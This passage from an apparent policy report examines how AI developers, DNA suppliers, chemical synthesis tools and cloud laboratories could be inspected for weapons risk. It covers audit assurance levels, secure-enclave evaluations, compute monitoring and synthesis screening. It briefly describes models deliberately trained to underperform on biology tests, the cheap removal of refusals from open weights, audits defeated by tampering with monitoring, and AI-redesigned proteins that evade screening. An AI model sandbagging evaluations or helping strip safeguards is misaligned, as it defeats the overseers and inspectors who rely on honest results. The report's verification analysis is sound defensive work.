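The thresholds leave out most of the specialised tools. Evo 2, for example, was trained with less computation than the European threshold and about one-fiftieth of the Californian one. The European rules probably do not cover it for another reason too: the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose mainly if it can generate language, images or video, and Evo 2 generates DNA sequences. Vendors of synthesis-planning software and operators of cloud laboratories also fall outside the duties on frontier developers, unless they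 train a very large model themselves.

A company with revenue below $500 million is exempt from the main Californian duties, even if its model is powerful. This spares start-ups the paperwork, but a model's ability to help with a weapon does not depend on its developer's revenue. The European rules formally cover foreign developers of open-weight models if they offer those models in Europe. However, a fine would be difficult to collect from a company with no office or revenue there, and withdrawing the model would not delete copies already downloaded.

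Regulators have even less legal power over people who alter a published model. The Commission's guidelines generally treat them as the new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computation used for the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so the person who does it has no duty to publish a plan, hire an auditor or give a tester access, though they may be breaking some other law.

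Governments have also exempted themselves. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the American and British arrangements cover commercial developers. A state that trained its own model to design weapons would be bound only by the weapons treaties.

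## How an inspection of an AI developer would work without exposing its secrets

Inspectors with a legal right to enter an AI company would still need a way to check what it had declared. A developer about to release a new model can claim that the model is below the threshold for biological weapons, or accept that it may be above the threshold and claim that the company's safeguards work. An inspection has to test that claim without revealing the model's weights or the company's training methods. No treaty body has done this, but outside evaluators have tried most of the steps at the companies' invitation.

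### From the claim to the model in service

The claim that a model is "below the threshold" is too vague to inspect. The inspectors and the company would have to agree on which version of the model it covers, what tools that version can use, what kind of user the threshold concerns, and how hard testers should try to draw out dangerous answers. A developer usually runs many versions at once, including research models, previews for partners and models adjusted for one customer, so an auditor can be right about the best-known version and miss a more dangerous one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of this "portfolio blindness". This step fails if the company's list of versions is incomplete.

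The two claims need opposite tests, so inspectors should get the model both as customers use it and with its filters off, preferably in a version the company never trained to refuse. Companies have already opened unreleased models to outsiders. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, though METR was studying whether AI agents might misbehave, not whether they could help with weapons. A dishonest company could supply a copy it had trained to do badly at biology. Inspectors could make this harder by asking for copies saved at several stages of training, because the company would then have to explain a sudden fall in only the biology scores.

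The inspectors should run their own questions on a system that the company can't watch, because a company that saw the questions could train later models on them. They should also repeat a random sample of the company's tests. If the company had declared 400 results and falsified 20, a sample of 30 would include at least one false result about 80% of the time. Repeating tests would not reveal a bad result that the company had left out of its declaration.

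Inspectors would look for omissions by reading training logs, decisions to release models and, for the claim about safeguards, a sample of flagged conversations. Careful reading can also expose weak reasoning. In May 2026 METR reviewed part of an Anthropic Risk Report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with problems in its sample size and framing. That part was about AI research, but the same kind of review would suit a report on biological weapons. Reading records works less well if staff write them with inspectors in mind or discuss the worst results only in person.

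Interviews can fill some of those gaps if employees feel free to talk. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside assessor at OpenAI, has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The dismissals may still discourage other staff from talking to inspectors.

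Inspectors also have to confirm that customers are using the same model that the inspectors tested. They can do part of this with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing even one weight produces a completely different one, and nobody can work out the weights from the hash. If the hash of the file on the company's servers matches the hash of the tested file, the two files are identical. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the hash would change whether the company had harmlessly compressed the model or retrained it for weapons work.

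A matching file could also sit unused on a server while another model answered customers. Auditors can check for this by asking both models the same questions and comparing the patterns in their answers. They also need to check the filters, instructions and tools around the model, because the same weights can be safe in one product and dangerous in another.

These findings can go out of date within days. Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology filters, for example, would have undermined any July test of those filters. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when the conditions behind them change. They suggest reviewing a company's management once or twice a year and its models after each release or serious incident, and using software to monitor its fast-changing settings continuously.

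### How much the auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it could find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Questions to several versions, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that only skilled questioning reveals; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
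| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models in full; any process, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
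| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Records across all hardware that reveal tampering; short-notice visits; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 could be achieved immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

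An AAL-1 audit can disprove the claim that a model is below the threshold, because a few clearly dangerous answers would be enough. Finding none is weak evidence for the claim, since the auditor has to assume that the company is honest. Checking that safeguards hold requires at least AAL-2, because the auditor has to look beyond the public product. An AAL-1 audit would probably have missed that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for about eleven months. A treaty between rivals would need AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade" and consider infeasible today.

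### Tests in which neither side sees the other's data

A secure enclave may let inspectors test a company's model without the company handing over its weights or the inspectors handing over their questions. The enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a hash of the software it is running. Both sides check that the signed hash matches that of the program they agreed on before they send in the model and the questions. The enclave then runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

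OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain that they replaced the secret material with GPT-2, a small model OpenAI published in 2019, and five rows from a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio. Each side first released an invented version of its material so a researcher could write the test program without seeing the real version. Both organisations then reviewed and approved the program. The enclave received the model and the questions through encrypted channels, ran the test and sent the results to the researcher.

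Neither side had to give the other its file, but the pilot did not hide the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes. Computation took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can follow such a procedure, but weak evidence that the procedure protects secrets, because none were at stake.

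*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, announced by Google DeepMind in August 2026, in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) put unpublished questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, some about CBRN weapons and explosives. AVERI did not see the model's weights, and Google did not see the questions or the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own questions.

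The protection still depended on Google, though. The enclave was in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and checked the report on its software. Some of Google's code for running the model was also too difficult to replace with open code, so AVERI had to accept parts that it could not fully inspect. Relying on Google was reasonable for a test meant to keep questions from leaking into future training, but an inspector who suspected Google of cheating would need stronger safeguards.

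The test was also some way below frontier scale. Flash Lite is a light model from an older Gemini generation, and it ran on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights. The 2024 pilot's organisers warn that when a model is split across chips, the timing of messages between them could reveal something about it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, wrote that the approach piloted in 2024 could work at scale today. That seems too optimistic, given the problems the later test had with a small model. Harack also cautions that current enclaves may not withstand a determined attack by a state such as the United States or China.

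### Six ways to check the use of computing power

In an enclave, inspectors can test only the model that the company puts into it. To look for undeclared models, they could check how the company uses its chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. It argues that each layer could verify compliance alone if states built it fully, and that several together would make up for one another's weaknesses.

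| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of what they run for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but serious security problems remain |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Some could fit existing chips, but much of the technology still needs development |
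| Sensors | Meters measure power use, for example, and analysts check whether the declared work accounts for it | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through a protected channel | Ready to set up, but success depends on who speaks up |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions between accounts | Simple and familiar, but some people lie well |
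| National intelligence | States use their own spies and electronic surveillance | Available now, but other states find the evidence hard to check |

The layers that rely on people are therefore the ones states could use soon. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the hardware layers until research has advanced substantially. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Software can already identify AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but only where the operator cooperates, and nobody has systematically tested it against one who disguises the work. Power use alone isn't enough to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

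Even perfect records of computing power would not show what a model knows about weapons. Training the genome model Evo 1 took roughly 10²² operations. If a modern chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100 chips could do that in about three days:

*10²² ÷ (100 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 250,000 seconds ≈ 2.9 days*

Training a model like Evo 1 would take about 7,000 chip-hours. A company running 10,000 chips for 90 days has 21.6 million chip-hours to account for, so the training would be only 0.03% of the total, too little for inspectors to notice. Removing a larger model's refusals could be just as hard to detect.

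Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even if inspectors could prove a company had stayed below a limit on computation, somebody would still have to establish that the limit reduced the danger. For CBRN, computing records are most useful for revealing that a large undeclared model may exist. Inspectors would then have to find the model and test it.

### When the test itself is dangerous

Questions that test whether a model understands biological weapons may themselves contain knowledge of such weapons, as Harack notes. The results can be dangerous too. A detailed report could show an attacker which model to use and what to ask it, and a description of a gap in a company's filters would be useful to an attacker until the company closed it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This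 is sensible for CBRN findings, provided the company has a deadline for fixing them.

Evaluators also have to guard their own systems. In October 2026, UK AISI said that it had recently changed how it secures its frontier evaluations and that more work remained.

The choice of inspectors is therefore partly a security decision. Inspectors may need a security clearance to handle nuclear questions, and governments rarely give clearances to foreigners. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see, and that laws or norms often protect even a model's answers about nuclear technology. The American order of June 2026 that suspended foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would presumably have barred foreign inspectors too.

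Enclaves solve only part of this problem, because they can hide the questions from the company but somebody with the right knowledge still has to mark the answers. They also make the inspector harder to supervise, since a dishonest one with secret questions and an unfiltered model could obtain weapons advice without the company noticing. The two sides could prevent this by letting only scores leave the enclave, but then software would have to mark the answers, and nobody could read an answer to check a doubtful mark.

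Alternatively, specialists cleared by the host government could write the questions and mark the answers, while international inspectors confirmed which model had answered, with which safeguards and after how many attempts. The inspectors could vouch for the procedure but not for the marking, so a government that wanted to protect its leading company could have the answers marked leniently. Including some less sensitive questions that the inspectors marked themselves would partly check this.

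### Inspectors who stay

The United States and the Soviet Union used resident inspectors to verify their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. A team of thirty Americans lived next to a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked the trucks coming out. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* Resident inspectors learn what normal work looks like and don't have to give notice of a visit, which makes them attractive for inspecting AI companies, whose models change often.

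In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. The following month Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

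This is the strongest arrangement of its kind so far, and it probably comes close to AAL-2. It is less suited to checking for weapons misuse, because an inspector needs customers' conversations to judge whether the company's monitoring works, and Anthropic's staff are not allowed to share customer data with METR. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators. It carries out narrow reviews and needs permission to publish them.

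OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors get access to unreleased models, source code and training data as each assessment requires. The assignments concern whether models behave as OpenAI intends and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't. None concerns CBRN. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues, it seems correctly, that they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-like access.

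The companies' main fear is that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the measures under discussion included having company staff observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The ban would have little downside beyond leaving evaluators with somewhat less experience, but an employee is unlikely to tell an evaluator about a hidden test result while a colleague is listening.

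*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, to inspect whole laboratories. Inspectors would work inside the companies with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. The companies already collect most of this information, so the inspectors would need little new technology. The proposal aims to enforce a slowdown in AI development, for which work logs are good evidence. The same access would also help CBRN inspectors find undeclared models and unreported tests, but they would still need specialists to judge a model's answers.

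### Finding the inspectors

Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. A larger team would be hard to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Thirty inspectors paid $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year, more than the $13 million it would cost to pay each of the OPCW's roughly 100 inspectors $130,000.

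The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years' service, so it regularly loses experienced people. An AI inspectorate would do better without such a limit, but it would still have to stop people moving freely between inspecting a company and working for it. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods in both directions, which would make the job less attractive to the engineers the inspectorate needs. The biologists and chemists who mark answers may be easier to recruit, because fewer of them could earn an AI engineer's salary elsewhere.

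Hiring a commercial firm avoids the pay scale but can create a conflict of interest. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A common fund, financed by a levy on all developers, would be a better source of money than direct payment.

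### Does more assurance always expose more secrets?

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. Daley argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that AI verification could fail in the same way. A party that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. Data that seem harmless today may also reveal more once better AI systems can analyse them. A long series of chip records, for instance, could show how often a laboratory runs experiments.

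Daley's partial remedy is "filterability", which means designing each check to separate evidence of compliance from the secret and to let the inspected party confirm what the inspectors kept. Inspectors at enrichment plants do something similar when they examine the pipes but not the centrifuges. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this would work for AI against a hostile state. Harack adds that people remember what they see, but both sides can examine a program in advance to make sure it keeps only what it needs.

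AI Frontiers argues that inspectors would reveal little new because states can already steal AI companies' secrets. This argument is unconvincing for CBRN. A company that may lose its training methods to spies still has good reason not to hand them over, and wide access to weapons-related test results would let more people learn where a model is most dangerous.

The trade-off is less severe when inspectors are checking a narrow claim. To judge whether a model would help someone with a pathogen, they mainly need its answers, not its architecture or the company's training methods. They may need to look inside the model if they suspect its poor scores are deliberate. In routine inspections, they could therefore rely on answers and a sample of records, and ask for deeper access only when the results were inconsistent. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion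 if a company refused such access without a good reason.

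## Checks outside the AI company: open models, DNA orders and laboratories

Inspecting an AI company depends on the company controlling its model, and it loses that control once it releases the weights. Inspectors could then read every log at Moonshot AI and test every version of Kimi K3 without affecting anyone who had already downloaded the weights.

Open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so verification also has to cover the places, many of them private firms, where people turn designs into substances or organisms.

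### Before and after the weights are public

After releasing an open model, the developer can't recall the copies, monitor their use or stop anyone from training out the refusals. Inspectors could use a hash to confirm that the published file is the one the company tested, but the hash wouldn't help them check altered copies that people run at home.

The useful inspection therefore comes before release, and testers have to assume that a user will try to make the model as dangerous as possible. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its staff trained a private version to be as capable in dangerous biology as they could make it. They reported that even this version scored below o3, a closed model the company already offered, and did not reach OpenAI's High threshold. This was the right kind of test, but OpenAI ran it on its own product, and nobody can reverse the release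 if someone finds a better training method a year later. A regulator would be justified in demanding a wider safety margin for an open release than for a closed one.

Inspectors can also check before release what the developer left out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this protection in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing texts on dual-use biology before training language models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing kind of text, much longer than models with earlier protections had, and were not noticeably worse at other subjects. But they could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it, and they were small by the standards of 2026. James Black and colleagues found, however, that further training restored part of the missing ability in Evo 2, a genome model whose makers had left out viruses that infect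 people. Leaving out data therefore makes misuse harder, but inspectors would have to measure how much harder for each model.

Attempts to make refusals hard to remove from the finished weights have a poorer record. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that small changes to the tests could overturn published claims of durability. An inspector should not accept a claim that weights are "tamper-resistant" until well-equipped outsiders have tried and failed to break the protection.

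Restricting open release would also have drawbacks. Laboratories that can't send confidential data to an outside company would lose a way to use AI, and independent researchers would need a developer's consent for each close study of a model. It would also make verification harder. The American testing centre could check DeepSeek's claims about V4 because the weights were public.

A developer could compromise by offering a new model only on its own servers for the first few months, watching for misuse, and then publishing the weights. Because open models are only three to eight months behind, that delay would be a substantial commercial sacrifice, and few developers would accept it unless their competitors had to do the same.

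### How a DNA company checks an order

Most laboratories order the physical DNA for a designed genome from specialised companies. Synthesis screening means checking whether these orders, or the customers who place them, are dangerous. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes the process from a DNA supplier's point of view.

A DNA order arrives as a string of letters, which software compares with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous germs or toxins. The software checks the order in short overlapping windows, so that a dangerous piece inside a long harmless order still produces a match. The 2024 American framework set the window at 200 letters, with a reduction to 50 planned for October 2026, according to a guide for suppliers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

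A shorter window catches smaller pieces. Even at 50 letters, there are 4⁵⁰ possible sequences, or about 10³⁰, so coincidental matches are not a problem. False alarms are more likely to come from genes that harmless organisms share with dangerous relatives. The 2024 framework let suppliers exempt sequences that matched the list but posed no known risk.

If a match looks serious, the company investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. It cannot decide from the sequence alone, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. The customer's good reputation is not enough either, as with trusted access to AI models.

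AI also weakens the first step. Most systems look for sequences that resemble known threats, but an AI design tool may be able to change a sequence a great deal while keeping its function. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts an October 2025 study in Science, which found that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past the screening software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the software's makers distributed fixes before the paper appeared. The industry's quick response is mildly reassuring, although it depended on well-meaning researchers finding the gap first.

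The remedy is to screen for what a sequence does. The 2024 framework was due to switch to that standard on 13 October 2026, but on 2 October Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised. A new policy replaced the framework three weeks after the switch was due.

Until then, screening depended mostly on goodwill. Many large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has a common screening protocol but is, as Gammack says, largely an honour system. Screening costs money and delays orders, and a supplier that skips it may win customers that a more careful competitor turned away.

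### The American policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. It binds organisations that receive federal money for life sciences research. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these organisations will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The policy takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027.

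To qualify, a supplier must screen every DNA order of at least 50 letters through an approved service, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules also cover benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the customer's laboratory. A new machine must run only jobs authorised by an approved screening service, with limited exceptions for offline use.

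Under the old framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, NIST will now write the standards, test screening services against them, and red-team both the services and the suppliers. The US health and agriculture departments will publish the list of approved suppliers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and it may face a fraud case under the False Claims Act. A single researcher's violation can count against the whole university.

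On paper this is better verification than any American rule provides for AI models, because an outsider sets the standard, tests compliance and can cut off a buyer's federal money. But it works only on buyers who want that money. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can buy from anyone, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening.

Experts quoted by Science found other gaps, according to 王's (2026) Chinese-language article *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but objected that it excludes orders shorter than 50 letters and that a buyer could split orders among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it does not affect the many benchtop machines already in use, since manufacturers can ignore its suggestion of trade-ins and buy-backs. She added that scientists can alter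 DNA in many ways without ordering a new sequence. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was unsure that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time.

The shortage of money may be the most damaging of these problems in the near term, because the policy depends on NIST's tests. Without those tests, the policy would move back towards self-certification.

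*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes what success might look like in 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applied to the suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would both screen and correctly identify dangerous sequences (0.8 × 0.9). Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave a would-be attacker unsure which suppliers might let an order through. That is sensible, but it conflicts with the usual verification practice of publishing who failed an inspection. The government could publish the list of approved suppliers and keep the detailed test results secret.

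### The call for a law

An open letter published on 3 June 2026 asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists, and top tech leaders want Congress*. Life scientists, security experts and former White House officials also signed, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

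The letter's signatories propose duties for DNA manufacturers, not AI developers, so Semafor was slightly misleading when it described the letter as a call for laws to prevent people from using AI to create biological weapons. An AI company gives up nothing by supporting regulation of another industry. The proposal is still a good one, and the signatories cannot simply be shifting the burden onto unwilling firms, since major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation for the whole market.

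The leading Senate bill is S. 3741, which Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced in January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers, and would set up a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills, have NIST test screening services against AI-designed sequences, and cover sales to foreign customers. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first. California has considered a similar bill, AB 1864, but Gammack fears a patchwork of state rules that buyers could easily get around.

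### Europe, Britain and China

The European Commission proposed compulsory screening of DNA orders in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, but the proposal will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member governments agree on a text. Britain asked suppliers to screen orders in guidance it published in October 2024, but did not require them to.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires buyers to register listed equipment and biological agents so that officials can trace them, and bars individuals from owning them. The law does not set out a procedure for screening DNA orders, but some Chinese suppliers voluntarily follow the international consortium's protocol.

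Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American customers. This is plausible for large exporters, but a supplier that sells only in its home market has no such incentive and would also be the hardest for American officials to test.

### The chemical counterpart

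Nobody screens chemical designs in this way. The most detailed official proposals are in the March 2026 report by the OPCW's working group, whose 15 members came from the organisation's scientific board, universities and the technology and chemical industries.

The group's proposed list of synthesis-planning vendors would record what each tool can do, how people access it, and whether the vendor checks users or filters requests. The secretariat could then approach the vendors whose tools matter most. The group suggests asking them to verify a user's identity, affiliation and purpose before giving access to advanced functions, to block attempts to design banned or especially dangerous chemicals, and to test models for dangerous abilities before release. The group borrowed much of this from proposals for biological design tools.

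These measures would suit a program that runs on the vendor's website. With an open-source planner, nobody checks the user, so the OPCW could do little more than know that the tool exists. The OPCW would also have to be careful with the list, because a published record of which vendors don't check their users would be most helpful to the people it wants to stop.

The working group also proposes four indicators of misuse, to be refined in workshops with member states. All of them have innocent explanations.

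| Indicator | Who would probably see it first | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Buying or making toxic or listed chemicals, or new variants of them, without a legitimate context | The chemical supplier or a cloud laboratory | Medical or protective research that the customer has not explained |
| Unusual patterns of queries on a synthesis platform | The platform's operator | A student exploring, or a company testing the software |
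| Anonymised connections for sensitive queries | The platform's operator | A drug company hiding its plans from competitors |
| Rapid development of new chemical ingredients | A cloud laboratory, or nobody if the work is in-house | Ordinary drug discovery |

The group also counts accidents and ignorance as misuse, so an indicator does not necessarily point to a crime. A single indicator should not make a chemist a suspect, but several together would justify asking questions.

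The report also recommends that the OPCW look for gaps in its own controls by using AI planning tools to search for ways of making known weapons from ingredients that are not on any list of controlled chemicals. This may be the report's most valuable proposal because the OPCW can act on it without any company's cooperation. The results would be dangerous if they leaked, so the OPCW would have to guard them as closely as inspectors guard a firm's secrets.

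The group also wants the OPCW to work with scientific publishers and to pair countries that have strong AI expertise with countries that have less. It addresses all 16 recommendations to the OPCW and its member states, and none binds a vendor.

### Cloud laboratories

A cloud laboratory's customers do not have to handle chemicals or equipment, so the OPCW's working group looks to controls inside the digital system, such as checks on who logs in, what job they submit and what records the operator keeps.

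Some of these checks are difficult because the work moves so fast. In a 2026 project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, OpenAI linked GPT-5 to laboratory robots and tried over 36,000 mixtures in six rounds to make a protein more cheaply. The Hindustan Times reports that the cost of the ingredients fell by about 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram. No reviewer could examine 6,000 mixtures a round one by one. But all of them served the same purpose, so a reviewer could have approved the project and set limits on which ingredients and products the software could choose. The machines should enforce those limits, especially in a self-driving laboratory, where the software chooses experiments that nobody had planned when the customer submitted the job.

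A cloud laboratory would be a good place for an inspection. Inspectors could compare its job records with its deliveries, stocks and waste, much as chemical inspectors do at a plastics factory. They could also interview the staff, since people still had to keep the laboratory running in the GPT-5 experiment.

Treaty inspectors are unlikely to visit cloud laboratories. Most of these laboratories work with quantities far below the tonnages that trigger routine chemical inspections, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The American DNA policy limits where a federally funded laboratory can buy its DNA, which is a partial check on biological work but not on chemistry. The policy does not require a laboratory to vet the people who rent its robots.

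Governments could extend the same approach by letting publicly funded scientists use only cloud laboratories that verify customers, keep job records and accept test orders from an outside inspector. Private customers would again fall outside the rule, but there are only 15 known operators, so a government could persuade most operators individually to adopt these checks.

### Where export controls fail

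Export controls bind companies directly and don't depend on a treaty's inspectors. A government lists sensitive goods, software and technical information, and a company needs a licence to send them abroad. More than 40 governments coordinate their lists of chemical and biological goods through the Australia Group, an informal body. Many also have a "catch-all" rule, under which even an unlisted item needs a licence if the exporter knows the buyer wants it for a weapon.

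The lists work best for physical goods. A licensing officer can ask who is buying a DNA synthesiser and may be able to check later that it is still at the buyer's site. American controls also cover some software for such machines. A general-purpose AI model or a synthesis planner is harder to fit into the lists because its makers did not design it for any listed item, and the catch-all rule helps only if the seller knows what the buyer intends.

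The United States has put model weights on its export control list, but the listing has had no practical effect. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The rule exempted published weights, as export controls generally do with public information. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to even one laboratory in many countries, but could have published them worldwide without one.

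Remote services create a different problem because a foreign customer who uses a model over the internet receives answers but not the software. American officials had generally not treated such use as an export, but the Commerce Department broke with that approach in its June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. The order covered every foreign national regardless of purpose, which shows how blunt export controls are.

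The OPCW's working group, citing research by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that a cloud laboratory can involve both kinds of transfer. If a customer sends instructions to a laboratory in another country and the laboratory posts back a listed chemical, ordinary controls apply. If the laboratory keeps the chemical and emails the measurements, officials have to decide whether the data count as controlled technical information, and the laboratory's staff may not realise that the data could be controlled.

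The US Treasury is also trying to control investment. A rule it proposed in October 2026 would restrict American dealings with certain foreign biotechnology companies, and its list of prohibited technologies includes some bioinformatics tools and cloud laboratory infrastructure, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*. The rule might slow the growth of foreign cloud laboratories, but it would not affect who uses existing ones.

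### RAND's nine measures

None of these checks would stop every attacker. RAND (2026) therefore proposed combining nine measures against AI-assisted biological attacks. According to RAND, a lack of materials or information may stop lone individuals with few resources. Well-funded groups and states can work around such barriers but may fear the cost or the risk of discovery.

| Measures | Number | Attackers they would mainly hinder | Main weakness |
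|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict dangerous information and AI tools, with protections for open models and managed access to sensitive ones | 3 | Lone individuals | Copies of capable models already in circulation |
| Screen more products and more customers | 1 | Lone individuals and small groups | Suppliers that no rule covers; states that make their own materials |
| Early warning, attribution of attacks and rapid response to outbreaks | 3 | Funded groups and states | Attackers who don't mind being caught |
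| Monitor the use of AI models and share warning signs | 2 | Groups that can get around the barriers | Models that run on private machines |

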